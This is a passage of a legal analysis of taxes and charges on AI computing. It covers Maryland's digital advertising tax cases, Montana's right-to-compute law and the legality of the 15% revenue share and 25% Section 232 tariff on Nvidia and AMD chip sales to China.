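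In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit held in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Brooke Lierman* that this rule violated the First Amendment. Customers could end up paying the tax either way, so Maryland had banned only a way of telling them about it. Maryland said it wanted companies to bear the cost, but the judges replied that the rule did nothing to achieve this and so failed even intermediate scrutiny. They suspected the real aim was to hide from customers who was responsible for higher prices. They left the remedy to the trial court, which later issued an injunction against enforcing the rule.

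A state that wants AI companies to absorb a token tax would have to control what they charge. The Fourth Circuit contrasted Maryland's rule with a Kentucky law that went further and forbade phone companies to collect a tax directly from customers. Another appeals court had treated that ban as a rule about conduct. A similar ban for AI companies would be easier to defend against a speech claim but hard to enforce, because a company can always raise its general prices and give another reason.

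Apple, Google and the streaming company Peacock paid Maryland's digital advertising tax for 2022 and asked for refunds. On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court, an administrative agency despite its name, ruled for all three in *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026). It relied first on the Internet Tax Freedom Act. Maryland has no statewide tax on newspaper, billboard or television advertisements, so the companies needed to show only that digital advertising was similar to these.

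The comptroller, the state's chief tax collector, argued that digital advertising was a new kind of business because software chooses in milliseconds which advertisement each person sees. The Tax Court called the question close in the abstract but decided that purpose mattered most. It reasoned that all advertising tries to persuade people to buy or do something, however the message reaches them.

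This approach could threaten a token tax, because a customer may ask a chatbot or an accountant the same question for the same purpose. However, the Tax Court distinguished the Arizona payroll decision, without rejecting it, as a case about software replacing human labour. What a chatbot does is much closer to that than to placing an advertisement.

The tax also failed three of the four *Complete Auto* conditions. As the table shows, a company can owe four times as much as another on identical Maryland sales because it earns more elsewhere. The Tax Court held that setting rates this way taxed activity outside the state. It also found that the $100 million threshold exempted nearly every Maryland company, and that companies received no extra services in return for paying the higher rates.

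Maryland has reasonable arguments on appeal. In *Maxwell v. Bugbee* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court let New Jersey consider a dead person's property in other states when setting the inheritance tax rate on property in New Jersey. In 2021, Washington's highest court upheld a 1.2% surcharge on banks with at least $1 billion in worldwide income. The Tax Court distinguished the Washington case because the surcharge was flat, was added to a tax that all banks paid, and was challenged only as discriminatory. The Tax Court's finding about services also looks vulnerable under *Commonwealth Edison*.

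The Tax Court's treatment of *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) is also weak. In that case, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not order states to keep sports betting illegal. Maryland argued that Congress likewise could not order states to leave internet commerce untaxed. The Tax Court answered that Congress has full power over interstate commerce but not over gambling. That does not address the Supreme Court's reasoning. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress could regulate sports betting directly, but objected to its giving orders to state legislatures. A better answer is that the Internet Tax Freedom Act protects private sellers from certain taxes, and *Murphy* allows federal laws that give private parties such rights.

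The Maryland Tax Court's *Peacock TV, LLC v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026) adds a First Amendment ruling. To apply the news exemption, officials had to decide whether a company was "primarily" in the business of "news", and the statute defined neither term. The Tax Court compared this to the magazine exemptions in *Arkansas Writers' Project*. It also suggested that a court could remove the exemption and keep the rest of the tax, because the legislature had added the exemption later. On that view, the speech claim would not have won Peacock a refund without the tax's other defects. The court noted that an exemption for nonprofit organisations might have been valid, since many local news organisations are nonprofits. A state that wants to spare newspapers' chatbots from a token tax could likewise exempt nonprofits.

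Maryland appealed in September (MediaPost, *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax*, 2026). The state had reportedly collected about $535.5 million by July and left it unspent because of the lawsuits, and an appeal could delay refunds (Avalara, 2026). The ruling does not bind other states, but Utah, Washington and Illinois have passed similar taxes, and companies have already challenged Utah's and Washington's (TaxProf Blog, *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next*, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) identifies three features that expose a state tax to challenge: thresholds based on worldwide revenue, application only to digital business, and exemptions based on content.

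Washington's computing surcharge has the first of these features, but it is harder to portray as a tax on outsiders because it has one rate, adds to a tax that other businesses also pay, and covers Microsoft and Amazon, both based in the state. A threshold based on compute could create a similar problem. Suppose two developers each perform 10^25 operations in a state, and the second performs another 9 × 10^25 elsewhere for the same model. If the state taxed only runs of at least 10^26 operations, only the second developer would owe tax, because of work done outside the state. The Tax Court's reasoning would count against that threshold. A flat charge on every operation performed in the state would avoid the problem.

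### Federal attempts to displace state AI law

Congress can also forbid state levies directly. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation in a large budget bill. The ban covered taxes and fees on AI models, with an exception for general laws that treated comparable systems the same way. It would have blocked a special state tax on tokens but probably not Chicago's cloud tax. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban.

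In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told officials to look for ways to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws they considered onerous. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the department has to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, as it tried to do when it joined xAI's suit against Colorado. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would displace state AI rules but spare state laws on compute and data centre infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permits. Such a law might leave room for a state tax on data centres.

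If Congress barred states from "regulating" AI without mentioning taxes, courts would have to decide whether a levy counts as regulation. The Supreme Court has been reluctant to read unclear federal statutes as taking away states' power to tax. A modest sales tax would therefore probably survive such a law, but one high enough to stop AI training might not.

### Montana's right to compute

Montana's governor signed the first state right-to-compute law on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computing resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning.

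The act's test is very close to strict scrutiny. The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It names some interests that qualify, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping nuisances from data centres. Even for these interests, the state would have to show that its rule was narrow enough. The Montana Legislature considered limiting the permitted interests to public health or safety, but dropped that limit from the final version.

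Under the act, a developer could therefore get the strict test without proving that a model's output is speech. Even if a court treated models as ordinary products, a company facing the 90-day testing rule from the earlier example could demand proof that a shorter delay would not work.

The act describes the restrictions it covers as infringing "fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court could read those words as a general description of any limit on computing, or as something the challenger must prove first. The second reading would make the act much weaker, because the challenger would still have to argue that the rule burdens speech.

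Whether a tax counts as a restriction is also uncertain. The act's definition of government actions lists laws, conditions and permits, among other things, but not taxes. A tax is a law, but the definition covers only laws that restrict the "common or intended use" of computing resources. A 2% charge on cloud bills would make computing more expensive but leave everyone free to use it, so Montana could argue that the charge does not restrict use. A charge of ten times the cost of a training run would be much harder to defend that way. A yearly tax on owning chips might fall outside the definition because it depends on ownership rather than use.

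If the act did cover a levy, the state would probably lose unless it had a strong safety reason. The need for revenue hardly fits the definition of a compelling interest. A charge meant to reduce noise from a data centre would serve an interest the act lists, but the company could argue that a noise limit would achieve the same reduction with less effect on computing.

Montana's right-to-compute act covers only state and local government. It expressly leaves federal law alone, and a state could not override a valid federal tax in any case. One legislature normally cannot bind the next, so Montana's legislators can repeal the act or pass a specific tax on computing that expressly applies despite it. The act therefore has most force against cities, counties and state agencies, which cannot repeal it. Voters in Alhambra, California, banned data centres with 84% in favour. A Montana town that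 wanted to do the same would have to justify the ban under the act if a court found that the ban restricted the use of computing.

Montana's legislature tried to strengthen the right to compute by declaring that the state constitution's protections for property and expression already include it. If the state's supreme court agreed, later legislatures would also have to respect the right, but the legislature's interpretation does not bind the court. In 2025, New Hampshire legislators proposed amending their state constitution, which would limit future legislatures without relying on a court to find the right in existing provisions.

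Supporters want governments to justify restrictions on computing before imposing them. The act's preamble says state and federal proposals increasingly threaten the private use of computers, and it links computing to economic growth and national security. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* argues that the act fills a gap in AI law. A general right to compute may also protect researchers and small companies that cannot afford to fight each new rule.

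The main objection is that a state may need to act before it has strong evidence of harm. The act also lets judges second-guess ordinary economic rules, a concern Justice Breyer raised in *Sorrell*. According to Captain Compliance, a privacy-software company, some critics make the opposite objection, that the state can still require age checks and other limits if it meets the test.

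## The government's case for charging on chip sales to China

State and city levies raise the cost of computing inside the United States, while the federal government's charges on AI chips fall almost entirely on chips bound for China. The first federal charge was a share of sales revenue, based on an understanding with the companies. The second is an import tariff, for which the government has a much stronger legal case.

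### From a 15% share to a 25% tariff

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within earlier export limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. In August the government granted some licences, and President Trump announced that the United States would receive 15% of the revenue from the H20 and AMD's comparable chip, the MI308.

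Nvidia said in a filing that month, quoted by Capital Brief, that officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. In the financial year to 25 January 2026, the company made about $60 million from licensed H20 sales, so a 15% share would have been about $9 million. Nvidia mentioned no payment to the government in its account of those sales. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that her company was prepared to pay 15% if it shipped the MI308.

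On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and that the government would take 25%. He said the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and others. The White House said the government would collect the money as a tariff when the chips arrived for testing.

Two documents put this into effect in January 2026. Trump signed Proclamation 11,002 on 14 January, imposing a 25% tariff from the next day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also took effect on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences to send these chips to China. It now considers each application individually if the exporter meets certain conditions. For example, the exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders. Its exports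 of a product to China also may not exceed half the amount it has shipped to customers in the United States, so a company that had delivered a million H200s there could export up to 500,000 to China.

Some press reports wrongly attribute the charge to the BIS rule. Business Today, for instance, describes the rule as requiring that the United States receive 25% of any revenue. The rule contains no such condition, and the Congressional Research Service confirms that it does not address the charge. The charge's absence from the rule matters because ECRA bans licence fees. The government can argue that the licence is free and that the tariff rests on a different statute.

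### One chip on its way to China

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for shipments that start abroad, so the finished chips have to go from Taiwan to the United States before they can go to China.

An independent laboratory in the United States checks that the chip's performance is within the permitted limits. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch, which leaves many of the chips sent there untested. The test must take place inside US customs territory, which excludes foreign-trade zones (sites where companies can hold and process foreign goods before any duty is due).

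When the chip enters the United States, Nvidia owes 25% of its customs value. Press reports have put the price to Chinese buyers near $27,000, which would make the tariff at most about $6,750. The customs value may be well below that price, because customs officers normally start from the price in the sale that brings goods into the country. For an H200, this could be what Nvidia pays its manufacturer in Taiwan, not what the Chinese customer later pays Nvidia. Officers would then add the value of any materials Nvidia supplied to the manufacturer, such as memory chips, but not the value of design work done in the United States, which accounts for much of an H200's price. If the customs value were $10,000, the tariff would be $2,500, or about 9% of the $27,000 price.

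A company that re-exports goods can usually reclaim up to 99% of the duty, a refund called drawback. Testing does not count as using the goods, so an H200 would normally qualify, and Nvidia would recover $6,682.50 of a $6,750 payment. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), rules out drawback. Trump also denied drawback on his 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs, but steel that stayed in the United States was generally subject to those tariffs too, whereas most H200s that stay are exempt from this one.

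### Licences and sales

Companies applied to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates the approvals to December 2025 through May 2026. Business Today reports that Tencent received permission for all 150,000 chips it wanted, but Alibaba received permission for only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. If every approved chip had cost $27,000 and customs had applied the tariff to that price, the tariff would have raised $5.9 billion.

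The actual sum is certainly much smaller. The entries in the committee's records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Buyers had received no H200s by May, and in July BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026)).

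Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers the whole Hopper family of chips and that Nvidia did not report H200 sales separately, although several reports describe it as H200 revenue. If it had all come from H200s and customs had valued them at the sale price, the tariff would have been $600 million.

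On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Beijing had been restricting imports of the H200, and Republic World says about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion pays for only about 89,000 chips, so Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of that stock as sales. Any of those chips that passed through the United States under the licensing rule would already have incurred the tariff, and Nvidia could not reclaim it even if China never admitted them.

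### Section 232 as authority for a charge

Under Section 232, the Commerce Department must make a finding before the President may "adjust the imports" of a product. That phrase does not mention tariffs. When President Ford added a licence fee to imported oil, set to rise in steps to $3 a barrel, a group of states and utilities argued that the law allowed only direct controls such as quotas. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the fee in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976). It reasoned that a fee affects imports through their price much as a quota does through their quantity, and that Congress had not meant to limit the President to quotas.

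The government's case rests on *Algonquin*, which established that the President can use Section 232 to collect money. In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court cited Section 232 as an example of a statute that authorises duties. The oil fee in *Algonquin* also paid for an import licence, so a charge can fall under Section 232 even if the payer receives a permission in return.

The government also followed the required procedure. Commerce opened its investigation in April 2025 and reported on 22 December, within the 270 days the statute allows, and Trump acted about three weeks later. According to the proclamation, Commerce found that the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about a tenth of the chips it needs. The proclamation describes the 25% tariff as the first phase of a plan, with broader semiconductor tariffs to follow trade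 negotiations.

Courts have given presidents considerable freedom in carrying out such plans. In *Transpacific Steel v. United States* (2021), an importer challenged Trump's decision in August 2018 to double the tariff on Turkish steel to 50%. The importer argued that Trump had acted after the statutory deadline and had no good reason to single out Turkey. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most tariff cases, ruled 2–1 for the government. It held that a president may adjust a plan after the deadline and applied the deferential rational-basis test to the choice of Turkey. In *PrimeSource v. United States* (2023), the same court let Trump extend the steel tariffs to products made from steel, such as nails, almost two years after he first imposed them.

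In these cases a challenger had to show a clear misreading of the statute, a significant procedural violation or action outside the President's authority. Judges are even less willing to question the President's view of the facts. In *United States v. George S. Bush & Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to examine whether the evidence justified a higher duty on canned clams from Japan.

The Congressional Research Service notes that this deference may be weakened by *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves rather than simply accept an agency's reasonable reading. The effect on Section 232 may be modest, because the Federal Circuit analyzed the statute's text and history in both steel cases and Congress can still give officials discretion under *Loper Bright*. But the government will find it harder to win by arguing only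 that its reading of "adjust" is possible.

### Whether the tariff adjusts imports

The government still has to explain how a tariff on chips bound for China adjusts American imports. President Ford's fee on imported oil gave refiners a reason to buy less of it. But an H200 sold to a Chinese customer would normally never enter the United States, and it enters only because BIS requires it to be tested there. In *Algonquin*, the Supreme Court warned that an action is not authorized merely because it has "even a remote impact on imports".

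The government's best reply draws on the proclamation, which cites Commerce's finding that imports of AI chips threaten national security when they do not contribute to building the American technology supply chain. The tariff follows that finding closely, exempting chips for American data centres, start-ups, research, repairs, public bodies and most other domestic uses. On this view, Trump charged only the imports that do not benefit the country. That choice seems no less rational than singling out Turkey for higher steel tariffs.

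A government lawyer could also argue that a 25% tariff helps preserve manufacturing capacity for American buyers by discouraging production for China. TSMC can make only a limited number of advanced chips, and those it makes for China use production lines that might have served American buyers. Officials already address this concern in the BIS rule, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not divert capacity from American customers. But the certification also weakens the argument, because if it is true, the sale does not cause the harm that the tariff would prevent.

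The finding explains why a chip bound for China does not help the United States, but it explains less well how the chip does harm by spending a few days in an American laboratory. The government's case is therefore strongest if a court asks only whether the President chose a permitted measure after a proper investigation, and weaker if the court also asks how the measure affects these imports.

The tariff does not apply to chips made in the United States, even when they are sold to China. Supporters can argue that this proves the charge is a real import tariff, because it rewards domestic production. The Congressional Research Service accepts that a manufacturer could avoid the charge by producing chips in the United States. For now the exception seems mostly theoretical, since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and few companies would build an American production line for a chip two generations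 behind Nvidia's newest. Supporters also note that the tariff might apply to some chips for domestic use, but the exemptions leave few of these for it to cover, and the law firm White & Case describes the tariff as applying to chips "not intended for use in the United States" (*President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, 2026).

### Goods that enter the country and leave again

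The closest precedent on goods that pass through the United States is *Nufarm America's v. United States*. Nufarm, a maker of farm chemicals, imported chemicals under a temporary import scheme that let it process them duty-free if it later exported them. It then sent the products to Canada. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement, the United States had agreed not to let companies avoid duty this way on goods bound for Canada or Mexico, so a customs regulation required companies to pay the duty after export.

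Nufarm argued that a duty triggered by an export was an export tax, which the Export Clause forbids. The Court of International Trade, a specialist trial court, rejected the claim in 2007, and the Federal Circuit affirmed in 2008. The courts reasoned that Nufarm owed the duty because it had imported the chemicals, and that sending them to Canada only ended a temporary exemption.

*Nufarm* helps the government a great deal on timing. If a duty that fell due only after export could still count as an import duty, one that Nvidia pays on arrival should qualify more easily. The case also shows that planning to re-export goods does not by itself exempt a company from import duties.

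The exemption in Nufarm's case favoured exports, though, while the chip tariff's exemption favours domestic use. Nufarm would have owed the same duty if it had sold the chemicals to American farmers, so it was no worse off for exporting them to Canada. No tariff is due on an H200 that stays in an Ohio data centre, but the tariff is 25% on an identical chip that goes on to China. The Federal Circuit did not have to consider a tariff that treats exports worse than domestic sales, and a challenger would say this difference shows that the government is really taxing exports.

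### The power to refuse a licence

Supporters of the charge also rely on the government's control over exports. No company has a right to sell advanced chips to China. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), which concerned a law barring imports of low-quality tea, the Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. BIS describes its licensing policy as discretionary and could return to refusing every application. Supporters argue that if BIS can refuse every license, it can also grant one on terms that leave the exporter better off than a refusal would.

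Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) quotes Kessler as saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chinese companies that buy American chips keep using American software, and Nvidia earns money it can spend on research. A charge also gives the public a share of the profit from a sale the government could have blocked.

The argument works well for conditions on the sale itself, such as customer checks or a ban on military use, but it is less convincing for demands for money. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida agency refused to issue a building permit unless the landowner gave up more of his land or paid for improvements to public wetlands elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the agency's power to refuse the permit did not let it use the permit to extract something the Constitution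 protects. *Koontz* concerned the right to compensation for property, so it does not decide what the government may charge an exporter. But it does mean that the power to refuse a sale does not by itself justify every condition the government might attach.

### Whether the companies agreed

The 15% share had no statute or regulation behind it, so its best defence is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay. Federal law lets the Commerce Department accept gifts that support its work, and a gift is not a tax. The companies had expert lawyers and a commercial reason to accept, because keeping 85% of the revenue from a sale is better than losing the sale. They also bargained, and Trump told reporters in August 2025 that he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had negotiated the rate down to 15%.

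The same story makes the payment look like the price of a licence, because Trump presented it as his condition for approval. Nvidia, which did not describe the payment as a gift either, warned in its August filing that a government request for a share of revenue could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that did not have to pay (Fortune (2025)). The government had stopped the sales in April and offered in August to let some resume, so Nvidia needed its permission to reach those customers.

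A British case shows how a court might treat such an agreement. After the First World War, the official in charge of food supplies licensed a dairy company to buy milk in south-west England on condition that it paid two pence a gallon. The company agreed in writing but later refused to pay. In *Attorney-General v. Wilts United Dairies*, the Court of Appeal held in 1921 that the charge was a tax Parliament had not authorised, and that the company's consent made no difference. The House of Lords agreed the next year. The decision does not bind American courts, but its reasoning fits the 15% share closely. If an official could turn a tax into a contract by threatening to withhold a licence, the legislature would lose much of its control over taxation.

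Consent is a much weaker defence of the 25% tariff. Customs collects a tariff from any importer of the listed goods, whether or not the importer has agreed to it. Nvidia's consent is unnecessary if Section 232 authorises the charge, and would not supply the missing authority if it does not. Nvidia negotiated over its H200 licences. In February 2026 it had not accepted the proposed customer checks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). That shows it could bargain over licence terms, but not that it could bargain over the tariff rate.

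Supporters can still point out that Nvidia was free to give up the Chinese market, as it did in November, at least for the time being. But businesses can avoid most taxes by giving up the taxed activity, and that doesn't make the taxes voluntary. A distiller, for example, can avoid the federal duty on spirits by closing the distillery.

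## The case that the chip charges are unlawful

Opponents can challenge the charges on chip sales to China on three grounds, any one of which would be enough to win. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) bans fees for export licences, the executive cannot collect a tax that Congress has not authorised, and the Export Clause forbids taxes on exports even if Congress approves them. The 15% share of H20 sales had no published legal basis and is probably unlawful. The 25% tariff is a closer case because Section 232 authorises duties on imports.

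### The ban on licence fees

Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The 15% share looks like such a fee. Trump told reporters in August 2025 that when Nvidia's chief executive asked to sell the H20 in China, he replied that he wanted the company to "pay us as a country something, because I'm giving you a release". In Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, several former officials cite the fee ban. One of them, Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing in the Biden administration, called the legal authority "murky, even if these are side deals outside the licensing process".

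The government can answer that the ban covers only charges for handling an application. Submission, processing and consideration all happen before BIS decides. Nvidia owed nothing for applying, and it would have owed nothing if BIS had refused the licence or if Nvidia had sold no chips under it. The ban also appears in a part of ECRA about deciding applications quickly and openly, next to a 30-day goal for most decisions, which suggests that Congress was thinking of filing fees. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not list the payment as a condition.

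This reading would oddly bar BIS from charging $100 to process an application while letting it demand millions of dollars to approve one. Congress also chose the broad phrase "in connection with". If Trump allowed the sales because Nvidia agreed to pay, the payment was part of how the government considered the application. A court would probably find this argument persuasive for the 15% share.

The tariff is harder to fit within the ban, because Customs collects it under a different statute. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that this separation is only formal. Exporters have to bring the chips through the United States to use their licences, so in her view the government has just moved collection from BIS to the customs entry. ECRA's ban does not name an agency, so it could cover Customs as well. The Congressional Research Service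 notes that the tariff and the new licensing rule came out together, and that the ban's phrase "in connection with" arguably covers a fee imposed under another law. Trump said that the United States was "getting 25 percent of the chips in terms of the dollar value".

But a company can owe the tariff without needing a licence. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, which its annex in the Federal Register defines as facilities that require more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. A large, long-established company that installed H200s in a 20-megawatt facility might not qualify for this exemption or the one for start-ups. If customs valued each chip at $10,000, the company would owe $2,500 per chip without applying to BIS. A company can also need a licence without owing the tariff, if it makes its chips in the United States. Opponents of the tariff would reply that both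 cases are mostly hypothetical, because the Commerce Secretary can exempt more domestic uses at any time and TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.

As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no court decision interpreting the fee ban. The lack of precedent is a bigger problem for opponents than for the government, because ECRA exempts BIS from the usual form of judicial review. Dong relies on an exception that allows review when an agency violates a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. Congress clearly prohibited licence fees, but a judge could doubt that it clearly prohibited an import tariff on the licensed goods.

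### Taxes that Congress did not authorise

The executive needs a statute even to charge people for some government services. A 1952 law lets federal agencies charge for services and other things of value. The Federal Communications Commission used it to charge cable television systems 30 cents a year per subscriber, to recover what it spent on regulating them. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court distinguished fees from taxes, reasoning that an agency may charge a fee when someone asks for a particular benefit, such as a permit, that other members of the public do not share. Making an industry pay for regulation that also benefits the public, the Court reasoned, is closer to taxation, which is a job for Congress. It therefore read the 1952 law as allowing only fees based on the value of the service to the recipient, and sent the case back.

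Dong argues that the 15% share is a tax under this test, because Trump wanted money for the country and was not trying to recover BIS's costs. But Nvidia did ask for a particular benefit, permission to sell in China, which was worth a great deal to it. A government lawyer could argue that 15% of the revenue reflects that value.

That defence probably fails for two reasons. The 1952 law requires agencies to set their charges by regulation, and the government never published one for the 15% share. The more specific ban in ECRA would also override a general power to charge for licences. The amount would be hard to justify in any case. The *Draft Report on User Fees* (2023), written for ACUS, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, describes a recommendation to base fees on market prices where possible and otherwise on the agency's costs. Export licences have no market price.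 A 15% share of Nvidia's reported H20 sales would have come to about $9 million, and BIS probably spent far less than that reviewing the applications.

*National Cable Television* is a weaker precedent against the tariff. It limited what an agency may do under a vague statute, but did not stop Congress from giving the executive a broader power to raise money. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress may let officials set a charge, even if the charge is a tax, as long as Congress gives them a guiding principle. The argument that Congress may never delegate its taxing power would therefore fail, so an opponent has to show that Section 232 does not cover this tariff.

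Opponents have more recent support in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The emergency powers act lets a president "regulate" imports and exports in response to a foreign threat. Six justices held that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. The government could not name any statute that used the word "regulate" to authorise a tax. The Court added that the government's reading would also let the President tax exports, which the Constitution forbids.

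The government also argued that a president who may prohibit an import may take the milder step of imposing a tariff on it. The Court answered that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the other powers in the act, because they raise revenue. This reasoning badly weakens the claim that BIS may charge for a licence because it could refuse one. ECRA gives the executive power to control exports, which is no more a form of taxation than regulating imports is. Unless another statute authorises it, the 15% share has almost no defence except that the companies agreed to it.

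The chip tariff rests on Section 232, which the Supreme Court distinguished from the emergency powers act because Section 232 lets the President take whatever action he "deems necessary" to adjust imports and refers to duties elsewhere in its text. But the Court also declined to extend *Algonquin*, the oil-fee case, "any further". Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires a president who claims a power of vast economic importance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. An opponent of the chip tariff cannot count on that doctrine, because it lacked a majority and the tariff covers a tiny part of American trade.

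### A tariff on chips that are leaving

Opponents' remaining argument is that this tariff does not "adjust" imports. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people could describe the government as adjusting imports in order to impose tariffs. If Nvidia shipped all the chips BIS has approved, the testing requirement could bring in hundreds of thousands of chips that would otherwise never have entered the country, even though the policy's stated aim is to reduce reliance on imports.

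The tariff's technical limits also suggest that officials designed it around particular products. It covers chips in two narrow ranges. The lower range requires a processing score between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory speed between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which fits Nvidia's H200. The upper range fits AMD's MI325X. The tariff excludes Nvidia's older H100, which has about the same processing power as the H200 but slower memory. It also excludes the newer and faster Nvidia chips that American data centres now buy. A measure meant to reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI chips would more naturally include them.

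The timing supports the same conclusion. Trump announced the 15% share four months before he received the Commerce Department's report on semiconductor imports, and the 25% charge two weeks before he received it. An opponent would say that he had already settled on a price for access to China and used the report to justify it.

None of this proves the tariff is unlawful. Commerce had opened its investigation before Trump announced either charge, and courts seldom question a president's motives for adjusting imports. The opponents' best approach is therefore to accept the report's findings and argue only about what the statute means. The threat in the report is that the United States cannot make enough chips for its own needs. A charge on chips for Chinese customers can increase the American supply only indirectly, by changing where manufacturers build factories or whom they supply. The government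 has to persuade a court that this is enough.

### What the Export Clause forbids

Even a tariff that satisfies Section 232 must comply with the Export Clause. In *Trafigura Trading LLC v. United States of America*, Judge Ho (2022) traces the clause to a compromise at the Constitutional Convention of 1787. The southern states were the main exporters and feared that a northern majority in Congress would tax them heavily. Northern delegates agreed to ban export taxes, and in return southern delegates accepted that Congress could regulate commerce by a simple majority. The Convention also rejected a proposal to allow export taxes for regulating trade but not for raising revenue. The government therefore cannot save an export tax by showing that it serves national security or trade policy.

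The Supreme Court has enforced the ban against small charges and against charges on things other than the goods themselves.

| Case | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Fairbank v. United States* (1901) | Ten-cent stamp on each bill of lading for exported goods | Struck down |
| *Thames & Mersey v. United States* (1915) | Stamp tax on marine insurance policies | Struck down for policies on exports |
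| *Peck v. Lowe* (1918) | 1% tax on a company's net income, including profits from exports | Upheld |
| *United States v. IBM* (1996) | 4% tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers | Struck down for policies on exports |
| *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998) | Harbour tax of 0.125% of a cargo's value | Struck down for exports |

The Court split five to four in *Fairbank*. The dissenters thought a stamp tax on a document was different from a tax on the wheat or cotton it described. The majority replied that Congress could evade the clause completely if it could tax the papers that every shipment needs. In *Thames & Mersey*, the Court applied the same reasoning to insurance, because exporters could not practically ship goods without it.

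By the 1990s the Court had become more tolerant of state taxes on imports and exports that treated all goods alike. In *IBM* the government asked it to relax the ban on federal export taxes in the same way, since the tax on foreign insurance did not single out exports. The Court refused by six votes to two, because the Export Clause contains no exception for fair or general taxes on goods already on their way abroad, even if the government taxes domestic goods too.

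In *Peck v. Lowe*, the Court unanimously held that Congress could tax income from exporting. A company that bought goods in the United States and sold them abroad had objected to paying income tax on the roughly $30,000 it earned this way in 1914. The Court upheld the tax because it applied to all kinds of business at the same rate, and the company owed it only on what remained after it had sold the goods and deducted its expenses. Congress can likewise tax Nvidia's profits from China under the ordinary corporate income tax.

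Like the tax in *Peck*, the 15% share came out of money from completed sales. But it applied to revenue, whether or not the company made a profit, and only to certain exports to one country, so *Peck* does little to support the government's case.

### The test for a user fee

The government can still charge exporters for services. In *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), tobacco exporters had to put a stamp on each package to prove that the tobacco was going abroad and so was exempt from the domestic tobacco tax. The stamp cost 25 cents at first and later ten, regardless of how much tobacco the package held. The Supreme Court upheld the charge as payment for that service.

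In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp* (1998), the government argued before the Supreme Court that its harbour tax fell within this exception because the money went into a fund for maintaining harbours, which exporters use. The Court unanimously rejected the argument, because a fee must "fairly match" what the exporter uses. The tax depended on the cargo's value, so it came to $1,250 on a $1 million cargo of jewellery and $12.50 on a $10,000 cargo of gravel, although a shipload of gravel needs a much deeper harbour than a crate of jewellery. About 4,000 similar claims were pending in the Court of International Trade.

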